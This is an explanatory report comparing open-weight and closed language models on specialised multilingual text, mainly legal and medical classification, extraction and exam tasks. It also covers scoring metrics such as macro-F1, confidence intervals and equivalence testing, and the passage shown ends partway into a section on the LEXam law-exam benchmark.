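# Open and closed language models on specialised multilingual text: performance, cost and dependence

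## What is being compared: open models, closed models and "comparable" performance

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. It does this using a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the program on a vast body of text. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with strong enough hardware can run the model. Others keep the weights private and sell access. Courts, hospitals and data-protection regulators handle specialist text in many languages. They have particular reasons to care whether models with published weights do as well as those with private weights, because their documents are often confidential and most tests of these models use English. Studies disagree partly because researchers use the words "open", "multilingual" and "comparable"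 in several senses.

### How a user reaches a model

A closed model is one that people can use only through its owner's service. They type into a web page, or their software sends text to the owner's computers through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to use another). API customers usually pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The owner receives everything the user sends, and can change or retire the model.

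An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, under a licence that may carry conditions. Running it on hardware that one owns or rents is called self-hosting. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, a Brazilian study of two tropical diseases, used ChatGPT-4o through OpenAI's ordinary web page but ran three open-weight models on a workstation at the University of Pernambuco, so that no input to those three went to an outside server. Self-hosting also lets a user keep a model unchanged. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers clinical text, notes that a laboratory can preserve the weights, prompts and software of a local model and repeat the work later, while closed models keep changing, often without a clear record of versions.

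Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves needs hardware with enough memory to hold it. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* puts the file for a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 at up to several hundred gigabytes. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) could not score models that exceeded the memory of its graphics processors.

A hosted open model lies between the two: a third party runs an open-weight model on its own servers and charges by the token. Using one is much like using a closed model, and the text still goes to an outside company, but a customer who dislikes the host can use the same weights elsewhere. Hosted open models are popular. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source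 AI* (2026). When a study tests an open-weight model through a host, its scores also apply to self-hosting if the user runs the same version uncompressed, but the host's privacy and price do not.

### Open weights and open source

Many papers call any downloadable model "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

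The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to share all the training data they legally can and to fully describe the origin, scope and selection of the rest. The same conditions apply to weights on their own, so a developer who publishes only the weights has not published "open source weights".

Few developers of open models release more than the weights. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe. Mozilla prints the older ten-point open-source definition for software beside this result, but the data requirement comes from the separate definition for AI. Outside that group, a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model, Apertus. The European Open Source AI Index, which scores models on their data, weights,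 code, documentation and licences, lists Apertus and OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, near the top. OpenAI's GPT OSS, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well below. The index treats openness as a matter of degree, and its staff write that very little of Llama is open except the weights.

A model's licence is separate from its data. In the licence survey *open source ai discovery*, 28% of the sampled models carried Apache 2.0 or MIT, both permissive licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, and 58% had an "unknown" licence. OpenRAIL-type licences, which restrict what users may do, are becoming more common on flagship models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have an approved licence, but that this does not make them open-source AI.

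A hospital or court can use a model only if the licence allows it. Without a description of the training data, outsiders cannot check whether it included the test texts. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama 3.1 405B, which it calls "open-source" although Meta released only the weights. To get around this problem, it adds 22 medical cases published after the model's training ended. Llama included the right diagnosis in 73% of these and 70% of the older cases, which is some evidence that it had not simply memorised the answers.

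### Specialist tasks and multilingual tests

A specialist task depends on the vocabulary and conventions of a field. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of English-language legal tasks, includes one based on American trademark law, which sorts names by how distinctive they are. Asked to classify "Trim" as a name for nail clippers, Claude-1, an early model from Anthropic, answered "suggestive". The right answer is "descriptive", because trimming is what the clippers do. A fluent speaker with no legal training could easily make the same mistake. In other tasks the text is plain and only the answer is specialist. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), patients describe their complaints in Bangla and the model chooses the branch of medicine.

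One way to build a test in more than one language is to collect native texts, as the Bangla and Finnish studies did. Native texts test a model on the language as people write it, but those with expert labels are scarce. Another way is to translate texts that already have labels. Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* that labelling native privacy policies in the 24 official languages of the European Union would require lawyers fluent in each language. They instead took two sets of policies that experts had labelled in English, translated them with the European Commission's machine translation service, and kept the English labels. Macro-F1, a score explained below, stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 across the languages.

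Translation keeps the task the same in every language, which makes the scores easy to compare. But the model is then tested on machine-translated Maltese rather than Maltese written by a lawyer. In this case, only one lawyer checked the translations, reading five policies in French, German and Croatian. The lawyer found some fragments that the service had left untranslated, which the team then repaired. Even documents that look parallel may differ. Of 59 pairs of English and German app policies in one of the source collections, only nine were nearly identical.

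The remaining option is to use different tasks in each language, often because the law differs. Scores from these tests cannot be compared across languages. If a model does better on American contract clauses than on Chinese criminal charges, the cause may be the language, the legal system or an easier set of questions.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the confidence interval

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It is misleading when one category is much larger than the others, and legal and medical categories are often very uneven in size. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of all categories with equal weight. For each category, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of items the model correctly puts there, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out.

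Suppose that a model sorts 100 contract clauses into three types:

| Category | Clauses | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 80 | 76 | 9 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Termination | 15 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Liability | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.33 |

Accuracy is 87%, but macro-F1 is (0.92 + 0.69 + 0.33) / 3, or 0.65, because the model misses four of the five liability clauses and macro-F1 gives that category the same weight as payment. A model that labelled every clause "payment" would reach 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.30. Guha and colleagues use a related measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of each category's items that the model finds and would be 61% here.

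Any such score comes from a sample of questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. For a share p of right answers on n independent questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n) and the interval as p ± 1.96 standard errors. An accuracy of 87% on 100 clauses has a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way. On 1,664 questions, the size of the Finnish test, the margin would be 1.6 points. This formula does not apply to macro-F1, which is not an average over questions, so researchers usually resample the data many times and measure how much the score varies.

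Translated tests need extra care because versions of the same question in different languages are not independent. Miller reanalysed results on MGSM, a school mathematics test with 250 questions and 2,500 items across its languages. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points when he grouped the versions of each question together.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

"Comparable" often means only that a statistical test found no significant difference. Buckley and colleagues wrote that Llama 3.1 405B performed "on par" with GPT-4 on 70 difficult medical cases. Llama listed the right diagnosis in 49 cases and GPT-4 in 45, with a p-value of 0.35. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers conventionally call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With only 70 cases, the data are compatible with anything from a 10-percentage-point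 lead for GPT-4 to a 21-point lead for Llama if the scores are treated as two separate samples. Comparing the answers case by case would probably narrow that range, but the researchers acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect differences.

This is why a failure to find a difference does not establish equality. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can arise because no meaningful difference exists or because the sample is too small or too noisy to reveal one. Whether a difference counts as significant can also depend on how many comparisons the researchers make. In the Bangla study, Google's Gemini was right on 17 narratives that xAI's Grok got wrong, and Grok was right on six that Gemini got wrong. The p-value for this difference was 0.035, but correcting for the testing of four pairs of models raised it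 to 0.104, which is not significant.

Equivalence is a stronger claim and needs its own test. Before looking at the results, the researcher sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that a user would accept as unimportant. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, checks whether the data rule out a true difference beyond the margin in each direction. If they do, the models are equivalent within that margin. In practice, the researcher checks that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports such a result for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters against GPT-4o mini. The margin was 0.25 points on a five-point rating scale, and the interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229.

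The audio model would have failed with a margin of 0.2, so the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of margin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) handles this well. It sets a margin of five points and claims equivalence with GPT-5.2, but only "near-parity" with Claude Opus 4.6, where the test succeeded at seven points and not at five. A real difference can still fall inside the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle test in English and Korean, all twelve models that scored above the floor were equivalent across the two languages within ten points, although four showed a detectable gap of up to 4.8 points. Whether ten points is tolerable depends on the use, and for sorting patients it probably is not. Many claims have no stated margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found no margin in any of 16 published claims that a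 compressed model equals its original.

A buyer may only want to know whether a model is good enough for the job. A score alone does not answer this, and Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, observe that the field has no agreed threshold. They propose comparing the model with the people it would replace. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The researcher sets aside each person in turn and counts how often the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and how often the reverse holds. The researcher then subtracts a small amount from the person's figure, because human labour costs more. If the model's figure is significantly higher than the reduced figure for at least half of the people, they consider its use justified.

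A model can pass this test and still trail the best closed model. Two models can also perform about equally well without either being good enough to use. On LegalBench's rule-recall tasks, which require a model to give the correct legal rule or citation, GPT-4 scored 59.2 and Claude-1 scored 57.7. The scores are close, but both are too low for lawyers to rely on.

### The starting point in 2023

Open-weight models had a mixed record in the first broad comparisons on legal text. *LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models on 14 tasks in Chinese law, from finding the relevant statute to drafting a court's reasoning. All the tasks were zero-shot, meaning that the prompt gave instructions but no solved examples. On a combined scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 69.63 and the best open-weight model, Baichuan2-13B-Chat, scored 48.04. The best model tuned specially for Chinese law, Fuzi-Mingcha,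 scored 40.62. The gap nearly vanished on the long written tasks, where Baichuan2 scored 58.40 and GPT-4 58.69, but those scores measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. Legal experts, asked to choose between a model's draft of judicial reasoning and the reference, preferred Fuzi-Mingcha's draft 65% of the time and GPT-4's 38%. On legal advice to the public, GPT-4 did better, with 85% against 51%.

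LegalBench, from the same year, covers 162 tasks in English, mostly on American law. Guha and colleagues ran 17 open-weight models on rented graphics processors and used three closed ones through their APIs. Flan-T5-XXL, an open-weight model from Google, beat GPT-3.5 on issue-spotting (deciding whether a set of facts raises a given legal question) by 66.0 to 60.9, and on rhetorical understanding (working out what a passage does in a legal argument) by 70.7 to 66.7. GPT-4 scored far higher than both, at 82.9 and 79.4. All but one of the issue-spotting tasks use posts from a single collection of requests for legal advice, so the lead there is based on a narrow range of text.

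Neither study tested an open-weight model with more than 13 billion parameters, while outsiders believed the closed models had hundreds of billions. The 2023 gap between open and closed models was therefore partly a difference in size. In 2024, Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama model that Buckley and colleagues tested, and by September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models generally lagged closed ones by about four months.

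## Classification and extraction tests in law, medicine and other fields

The most direct way to compare two models is to give them the same texts and check their answers against labels people have agreed on. In a classification test, the model chooses a label for a text, such as the topic of a speech. In an extraction test, it pulls specific facts from a text, such as the size of a tumour in a pathology report. Nobody has to grade long answers, so the score depends only on the labels, the prompt, the scoring rule and the model.

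### Legal text

Moran and colleagues built their 24-language privacy-policy test, published in July 2026, to support audits of mobile apps. The model reads a whole policy and lists the categories of personal data the company says it collects, such as contact details, location or health information. A keyword search would not be enough, because a company may mention location data only to say that it does not collect it. Each prompt contained the policy in one language, followed by instructions and two solved examples in English. The test is therefore few-shot, but the researchers did not adapt the prompt to any language.

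GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, scored between 0.908 (Irish) and 0.939 (English and French) on translations of OPP-115, a set of 115 website policies. On a set of app policies called MAPP, it scored between 0.912 (Estonian) and 0.931 (Romanian). GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, scored between 0.904 and 0.927 on the OPP-115 test, with a mean of 0.917, and cost far less per token. Neither model performed better on any particular group of languages.

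These scores are close, but they do not establish equivalence. The researchers set no equivalence margin and give no confidence intervals, and the 24 versions of OPP-115 contain only 115 distinct policies. They calculate F1 for each policy by comparing the model's list of categories with the experts' list, then take the mean, which they call macro-F1. Because this averages over policies rather than categories, a model could miss a rare category almost every time with little effect on its score.

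The texts are also machine translations, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate translation quality from model performance. The task may not require much command of the language. In a side test, GPT-4o translated EU data-protection documents into Greek, Slovene and Maltese much worse than the European Commission's translation service did, although the service may have been trained on similar documents. Yet GPT-4o's score for recognising data categories was within about three points of its English score in all 24 languages.

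The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence about newer closed models. Moran and colleagues kept GPT-4o because GPT-5 and later models do not let users fix the random seed or the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. Either GPT-4o or GPT-OSS-120B may have been trained on OPP-115 and its labels, since it is a standard public benchmark. Moran and colleagues note that GPT models also scored above 0.9 on a separate set of 120 policies in English, German, French and Italian. This is some reassurance about GPT-4o, but not about GPT-OSS-120B or smaller languages. Label leakage, where the text states the right answer, is mainly a concern in tests built on court decisions.

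The team then used GPT-4o in a real audit of Android apps in the Spanish Google Play Store. Of 2,187 apps with usable policies, 491 sent at least one kind of personal data that their policies did not declare. An English-only tool would have missed 310 of these because their policies were in Spanish. The audit shows that the method is useful, but its accuracy on native Spanish text was not measured because the policies had no expert labels. The audit also used an open-weight model, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to identify apps from public bodies by their store descriptions. It had an F1 of 0.974 on a hand-checked sample of 40.

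*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap between open and closed models, with Google's closed Gemini beating Meta's open-weight Llama by an average of about 24 percentage points. But this figure comes from XNLI, a general test with no legal content, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 73% in English and 56% in Thai, while Llama 3.2 scored 52% and 34%. Across the six languages tested, the gap ranged from 20 points in Bulgarian to 32 in Spanish.

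The Llama model in this comparison had only 3 billion parameters, and the researchers chose their models partly because they were free or cheap to use. In Thai, Llama answered "implies" to nearly everything and did about as well as random guessing. Unsurprisingly, the result shows that a very small open-weight model does worse than a commercial one.

Ioannou and colleagues did not run any legal test on both Llama and Gemini. Llama's only legal task was to summarise EU laws, 25 in each language. Gemini did the legal classification and performed poorly on the hardest task, sorting EU laws into 567 possible topics. Its F1 was between 0.18 and 0.21 in all six languages tested, including English. Gemini also judged whether clauses in online terms of service were fair to consumers. Its accuracy in English rose from 44% to 66% when the researchers told it to judge only the legal effect of a clause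 and not to hesitate over a strong label. This change was almost as large as the reported gap between Gemini and Llama, so a prompt that suits one model better could easily create or hide a gap between two models.

Government inspectorates have a practical reason to look only at open-weight models, since their inspections are confidential. They also rarely have labelled examples for each new area of law. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested ten such models for this purpose in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, a study at Leiden University. They used ContractNLI, an English-language test in which the model decides whether each contract supports, contradicts or does not mention each of 17 fixed statements. The 123 test contracts give 2,091 decisions. The researchers compressed the models to four bits per weight to run them on relatively cheap consumer hardware.

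Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, was the most accurate, at 81.2%. Qwen 3.5 27B scored 79.3%, and Ministral 3 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, scored 57.5%. Always answering "supports" would have scored 46.3%. The models had the most trouble with contradictions, which an inspector would particularly want to catch. Gemma's F1 on contradictions was only 0.443.

The test included no closed model, so the 81.2% result does not show whether inspectorates lose anything by keeping their documents in-house. Baratov and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on CUAD, which tests how well models find particular clauses in contracts. Closed models generally beat open ones there, and compression lowered scores. The ranking of the open models also changed with the documents. Gemma beat Qwen 3.6 35B on contracts, but Qwen did best on two sets of statements from American wills,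 one from Idaho and one from Tennessee.

Users who run a model locally can see the probability it gave to its chosen label. A reviewer could double-check only the uncertain answers if this probability reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the ten models, it did so consistently only for the two smallest Gemma models, which were less accurate overall.

### Hebrew and German text

Closed and open-weight models scored much closer to each other in a Hebrew test from October 2026. Keinan, Cohen and Tsarfaty (2026), in *HeRE*, gave models a passage from Hebrew Wikipedia and asked whether it stated a particular relation between two things, such as a person and their place of birth. They wanted to clean up a large dataset in which they had automatically matched passages with facts in Wikidata, a public database. A matched passage can mention a person and a city without saying that the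 person was born there. Two native speakers labelled 500 passages for the test.

GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 0.921, Gemini 3 Flash 0.917 and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B 0.915. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller closed model from Anthropic, scored 0.890. The researchers resampled the 500 passages 10,000 times to compare the best setup with the next five, all of which used Gemini or Gemma. The largest difference was 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.027. A user could therefore treat these models as equivalent under a preset margin of three points, but not under one of two points.

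The three leading models ranked differently when Keinan and colleagues averaged F1 over relation types instead of pooling all the passages. Gemini 3 Flash then led with 0.798, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.779 and Gemma with 0.771. All three scores fell by more than ten points, so the high pooled scores depend heavily on the common relations.

The researchers also chose the best prompt for each model on the same 500 passages, which makes every score somewhat optimistic. When they tried Gemma on 500 new passages, which were longer and included new relations, its F1 fell to 0.844. It scored 0.944 on new examples of familiar relations and 0.776 on unfamiliar ones. They did not run the closed models on this second set, so it is unknown whether the tie would have held. They warn that results on encyclopaedia text may not carry over to legal or clinical Hebrew.

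*NER-D* (Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues, 2026) is a German benchmark that covers both law and medicine. Its 13 datasets test named-entity recognition, which means finding the names and other key terms in a text and sorting them by type. These may be people and places in a news story; judges, statutes and case numbers in a court decision; or drugs and doses in a medical note. The paper compares three small open-weight models with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model from OpenAI.

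With instructions alone, Gemma 4 12B averaged an F1 of 0.507, GPT-5.4 mini 0.504, Qwen 3.5 9B 0.481 and Ministral 8B 0.430. GPT-5.4 mini did best on six of the 13 datasets, including both medical ones, and open-weight models did best on the other seven.

Both legal datasets were difficult for all the models. On German federal court decisions, with 16 types of entity, Ministral scored highest at 0.309, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.239. The models tended to put the same name under too many types. On documents about public services, no model exceeded 0.182. Brinner and colleagues attribute part of this to the fact that they had split the documents into sentences, although some labels depend on information elsewhere in the document.

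The result on court decisions also depends on the scoring rule. The scores above count an answer as right only if it matches the expert's text exactly, so "the European Court" is wrong if the expert marked "European Court". The researchers also calculated a more lenient score that accepts close matches, on which GPT-5.4 mini led on court decisions with 0.572 against 0.487 for Ministral. The lenient score is probably more relevant to a lawyer who only wants a list of the courts and statutes in a judgment. Averaged over the datasets, the models compare similarly under both rules, with Gemma at 0.663 and GPT-5.4 mini at 0.658 on the lenient score.

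The closed model in this comparison was a "mini" model, and the researchers gave it no solved examples. Gemma's average rose from 0.507 to 0.560 with five examples in the prompt. GPT-5.4 mini might have improved by a similar amount, but the researchers did not test this.

### Medical reports

Hospitals store a lot of information in free text that researchers would like to have in tables. The largest of these medical tests, *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025), ran 15 open-weight models on about 4,060 reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. Most were in Dutch, with 300 in English and 80 in Czech. The models had to fill in fields such as the thickness of a melanoma or the number of strokes visible on a brain scan. The researchers tried six ways of prompting each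 model.

Model size mattered little above 4 billion parameters. With the best prompt for each task, models of more than 150 billion parameters averaged 0.78, and models of 4 to 40 billion averaged 0.77. Only models of 4 billion or fewer did much worse, averaging 0.57. Models that their developers had specialised for medicine averaged 0.73, no better than general ones. A hospital could therefore use a model that fits on modest equipment, although the researchers ran everything on high-end graphics processors.

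Spaanderman and colleagues did not include a closed model, and compared the scores with how often human experts agreed with each other. The results were close:

| Reports | Best model | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans (Dutch) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (English) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours (Dutch) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Melanomas (Dutch) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sarcomas (Czech) | 0.76 | 0.78 |

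This comparison somewhat favours the models. The researchers scored each model against the labels the experts agreed on after discussing their disagreements, but scored the experts against each other before that discussion. An expert who makes occasional slips will agree less often with a colleague who also makes slips than with a corrected label. The researchers also picked the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt for each task, using the same reports as in the comparison.

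Scores on some fields were also well below the averages. Models did very well on fields with a clear answer, such as the amount of tumour in a lymph node, where the best model scored 0.98, but poorly on fields that require some interpretation. When asked whether a melanoma report was a revision of an earlier one, the best model scored 0.30, while agreement between experts was 0.59. The Dutch and English scores for soft-tissue tumours differ by six points, but the experts also agreed less often on the Dutch reports, so the difference may come from the reports rather than the language.

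*Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares open and closed models directly. It uses radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan, all in English because the study excluded Chinese-language reports. The hospital's software highlights alarming words such as "fracture" and "metastasis", which causes false alarms when a radiologist writes that there is no fracture. The models had to recognise these negated mentions. The test set contained 1,200 reports with 2,385 mentions of the alert words.

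With ten solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat scored an F1 of 0.974, Gemma 4 31B 0.957 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus 0.950. Gemma, the only one of the three that the researchers describe as open-weight, trailed GPT-5.3 Chat by a statistically significant 1.7 points.

Gemma missed more negations than GPT-5.3 Chat, and most of the difference came from the shorthand radiologists often use, such as "(–) Metastasis". Gemma detected 81.5% of the 169 shorthand negations and GPT-5.3 Chat detected 97.2%, a difference of about 27 negations. In ordinary sentences, such as "no evidence of infarct", Gemma detected 97.4% of 982 negations and GPT-5.3 Chat detected 98.8%, a difference of about 14. The gap would probably be smaller at a hospital whose radiologists write in full sentences.

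The prompt may have helped GPT-5.3 Chat, because a radiologist had refined it on that model. Weng and colleagues checked this by adding short hints for the other models. On a set of only about 80 reports, the hints raised Qwen's score and lowered Gemma's, so they did not explain the gap. The researchers also removed patients whose other reports appeared in the training and tuning data. Gemma then scored 0.963 and GPT-5.3 Chat 0.973, which narrowed the gap to 0.01.

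### Small models trained for one task

Instead of prompting a large model, a user with enough labelled examples can fine-tune a smaller one, which means training an existing model further on a single task. Developers can do this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or with one of its many successors. BERT analyses text but does not hold conversations or write essays. Most of these models have hundreds of millions of parameters and are cheap to run on one's own computer.

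*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned models of this kind with five closed and four open-weight large models. The models classified parliamentary speeches by sentiment and topic, news articles by topic, and web pages by genre. The texts were in Bosnian, Croatian, Macedonian, Serbian and Slovenian, with some in English for comparison. The large models received instructions but no examples.

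The researchers ranked ten models on each test set, with 1 as the best. On the 11 South Slavic sets, the average ranks were:

| Model | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 2.45 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 2.55 |
| BERT-type model | fine-tuned for each task | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 3.55 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | closed | 5.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open-weight | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight | 5.82 |
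| Qwen 3 32B | open-weight | 7.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | 8.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | open-weight | 10.00 |

Average ranks show the order of the models but not the size of the gaps, some of which were small. On sentiment, which has only three labels, most of the open-weight and closed models matched or beat the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models did better than most large models on genre, which has eight labels, and on topics, which have 17 or 22. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest that large models can already recognise sentiment because it is a broad concept, while the other tasks depend on specific guidelines that a model has to learn from examples. Their genre test used only 80 texts per language, and these were easier to classify than typical web pages because the researchers had removed many unclear cases.

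The fine-tuned model for parliamentary topics was also much faster, taking 0.02 seconds per speech against 0.6 to 1.4 seconds for most of the large models and 5.5 seconds for GPT-5. It cannot output a label that does not exist. DeepSeek-R1-Distill did so for 8% of the news articles, and the other open-weight models did so less than 1% of the time.

Fine-tuned models also did best in two of the English tests. On ContractNLI, a BERT-type model trained on labelled contracts was right 86.9% of the time, 5.7 points ahead of the best open-weight model. Gemma was better only at spotting contradictions. In the radiology study, BERT-type models trained on 4,200 labelled reports scored up to 0.985, slightly above GPT-5.3 Chat.

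Larger open-weight models benefit from fine-tuning too. Brinner and colleagues fine-tuned their three German models with LoRA, a method that reduces computation by training only a small set of additional weights. The average F1 rose to between 0.731 and 0.747, more than 20 points above GPT-5.4 mini. This shows what a user with labelled data can achieve without a closed model, but not that the open models are better in general, because GPT-5.4 mini was not fine-tuned. Much of the gain came from learning the annotators' habits, such as whether to include "the" in a name. On the agricultural dataset, which had only 581 training sentences, Qwen's score rose from 0.582 to 0.857.

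Fine-tuning helped less with German legal text. On court decisions, Ministral improved from 0.309 to 0.622, but Qwen and Gemma reached only about 0.40, which they could also reach with five examples in the prompt. On the public-service documents, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.369.

The main obstacle to fine-tuning is obtaining labels. Weng and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 63 to 126 hours to label their 4,200 training reports. A related dataset may not be a good substitute. For the Hebrew task, Keinan and colleagues had no large set of reliable labels, so they trained several BERT-type models on a Hebrew collection of sentence pairs similar in form to XNLI. The best model scored 0.779, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.915 with prompting.

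Some researchers therefore use a large model to label texts and then train a small model on them, a form of distillation. GPT-4o labelled the roughly 30,000 speeches used to train the South Slavic model for parliamentary topics. Because this smaller, faster model learned from GPT-4o's labels, its good results partly reflect GPT-4o's performance, and it is not surprising that the two rank close together. Users can run the small model without sending anything to OpenAI, but its developers needed a closed model to make it.

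An open-weight model may be able to do the labelling instead. Weng and colleagues trained ALBERT, a variant of BERT, on labels from each of their large models. It scored 0.972 with labels from GPT-5.3 Chat and 0.970 with labels from Gemma, which itself scored 0.957. On average, the choice of large model made little difference to the small one. Labels from human experts gave better results than labels from any large model, by about two points with large training sets and four with small ones.

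### Where the models tie and where they do not

The scores come from different tasks, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Best open-weight model, prompted | Best closed model, prompted | Best model trained on task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policies, 24 languages (Moran and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-120B, 0.904–0.927 | GPT-4o, 0.908–0.939 | not tested |
| Relations, Hebrew (Keinan and colleagues) | Gemma 4 31B, 0.915 | GPT-5.4, 0.921 | not tested |
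| Named entities, German, no examples (Brinner and colleagues) | Gemma 4 12B, 0.507 | GPT-5.4 mini, 0.504 | Qwen 3.5 9B, 0.747 |
| Negation in radiology, English (Weng and colleagues) | Gemma 4 31B, 0.957 | GPT-5.3 Chat, 0.974 | BERT, 0.985 |
| Four kinds of text, South Slavic, average rank (Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B, 5.73 | GPT-4o, 2.45 | BERT-type, 2.82 |
| Sentence logic, six languages (Ioannou and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B, 44% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 68% | not tested |
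| Contracts, English (Baratov and colleagues) | Gemma 4 26B, 81.2% | not tested | BERT-type, 86.9% |
| Medical reports, three languages (Spaanderman and colleagues) | Llama 4 Maverick, 0.81 | not tested | not tested |

Open-weight models came within about a point of closed ones at listing the data categories in a policy, judging a relation in Hebrew and, on average, finding names in German. They were behind on radiology negation, most of the South Slavic tasks and XNLI. The larger gaps come from the two papers published in 2025, which used older open-weight models and, for XNLI, a tiny one.

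Gemma 4 31B trailed the strongest competitor, a recent OpenAI model in both tests, by 0.6 points on Hebrew and 1.7 on radiology. The Hebrew result was a tie, but that test had only 500 passages, and the confidence interval for its largest difference reaches 2.7 points, so it could not have ruled out a gap as large as the one in radiology. The radiology test had more than four times as many items and was better able to detect a small difference. Gemma could well be one or two points behind on both tasks.

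Most of the closed models in these tests were not the strongest available. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash date from 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, while GPT-5.4 mini is a budget model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Chat were the most capable closed models in the 2026 tests, and OpenAI has since released newer ones. The tests usually left out the largest open-weight models too. Except for GPT-OSS-120B, no open-weight model that was compared with a closed one had more than 70 billion parameters. The very large open-weight models appear only in the medical study by Spaanderman and colleagues, where they did hardly better than the small ones.

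The evidence is most limited for multilingual legal text. Among these tests, only the privacy-policy study and the German benchmark compared open and closed models on the same legal task in a language other than English. The privacy-policy study used machine translations and a closed model from 2024. The German benchmark used a budget closed model, and both it and the open-weight models did badly on the two legal datasets.

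## Legal exam answers and legal translation

Much legal work has no single right answer, since two lawyers can give the same sound advice in different words and a judgment has many acceptable translations. Tests of such work therefore need a grader. Lawyers' time is expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The score then depends on the judge as well as the model under test.

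### How LEXam grades an answer

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 340 law exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. The exams come from 116 courses and supply 2,841 open questions, which need a written answer, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. The English and German questions are not translations of each other, because the researchers did not want translation to shift the meaning of legal terms.

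One open-ended exam question concerns a contract between two residents of Switzerland and one of France, which sends any dispute either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. One of the Swiss residents wants to start arbitration against the other, and the student must say whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act governs the validity of the arbitration clause. The professor's answer is no, because the Swiss Federal Supreme Court looks at who takes part in the proceedings, and both parties to this arbitration live in Switzerland. A language model answered that the Act did apply, cited the wrong article and scored 0.2 out of 1.

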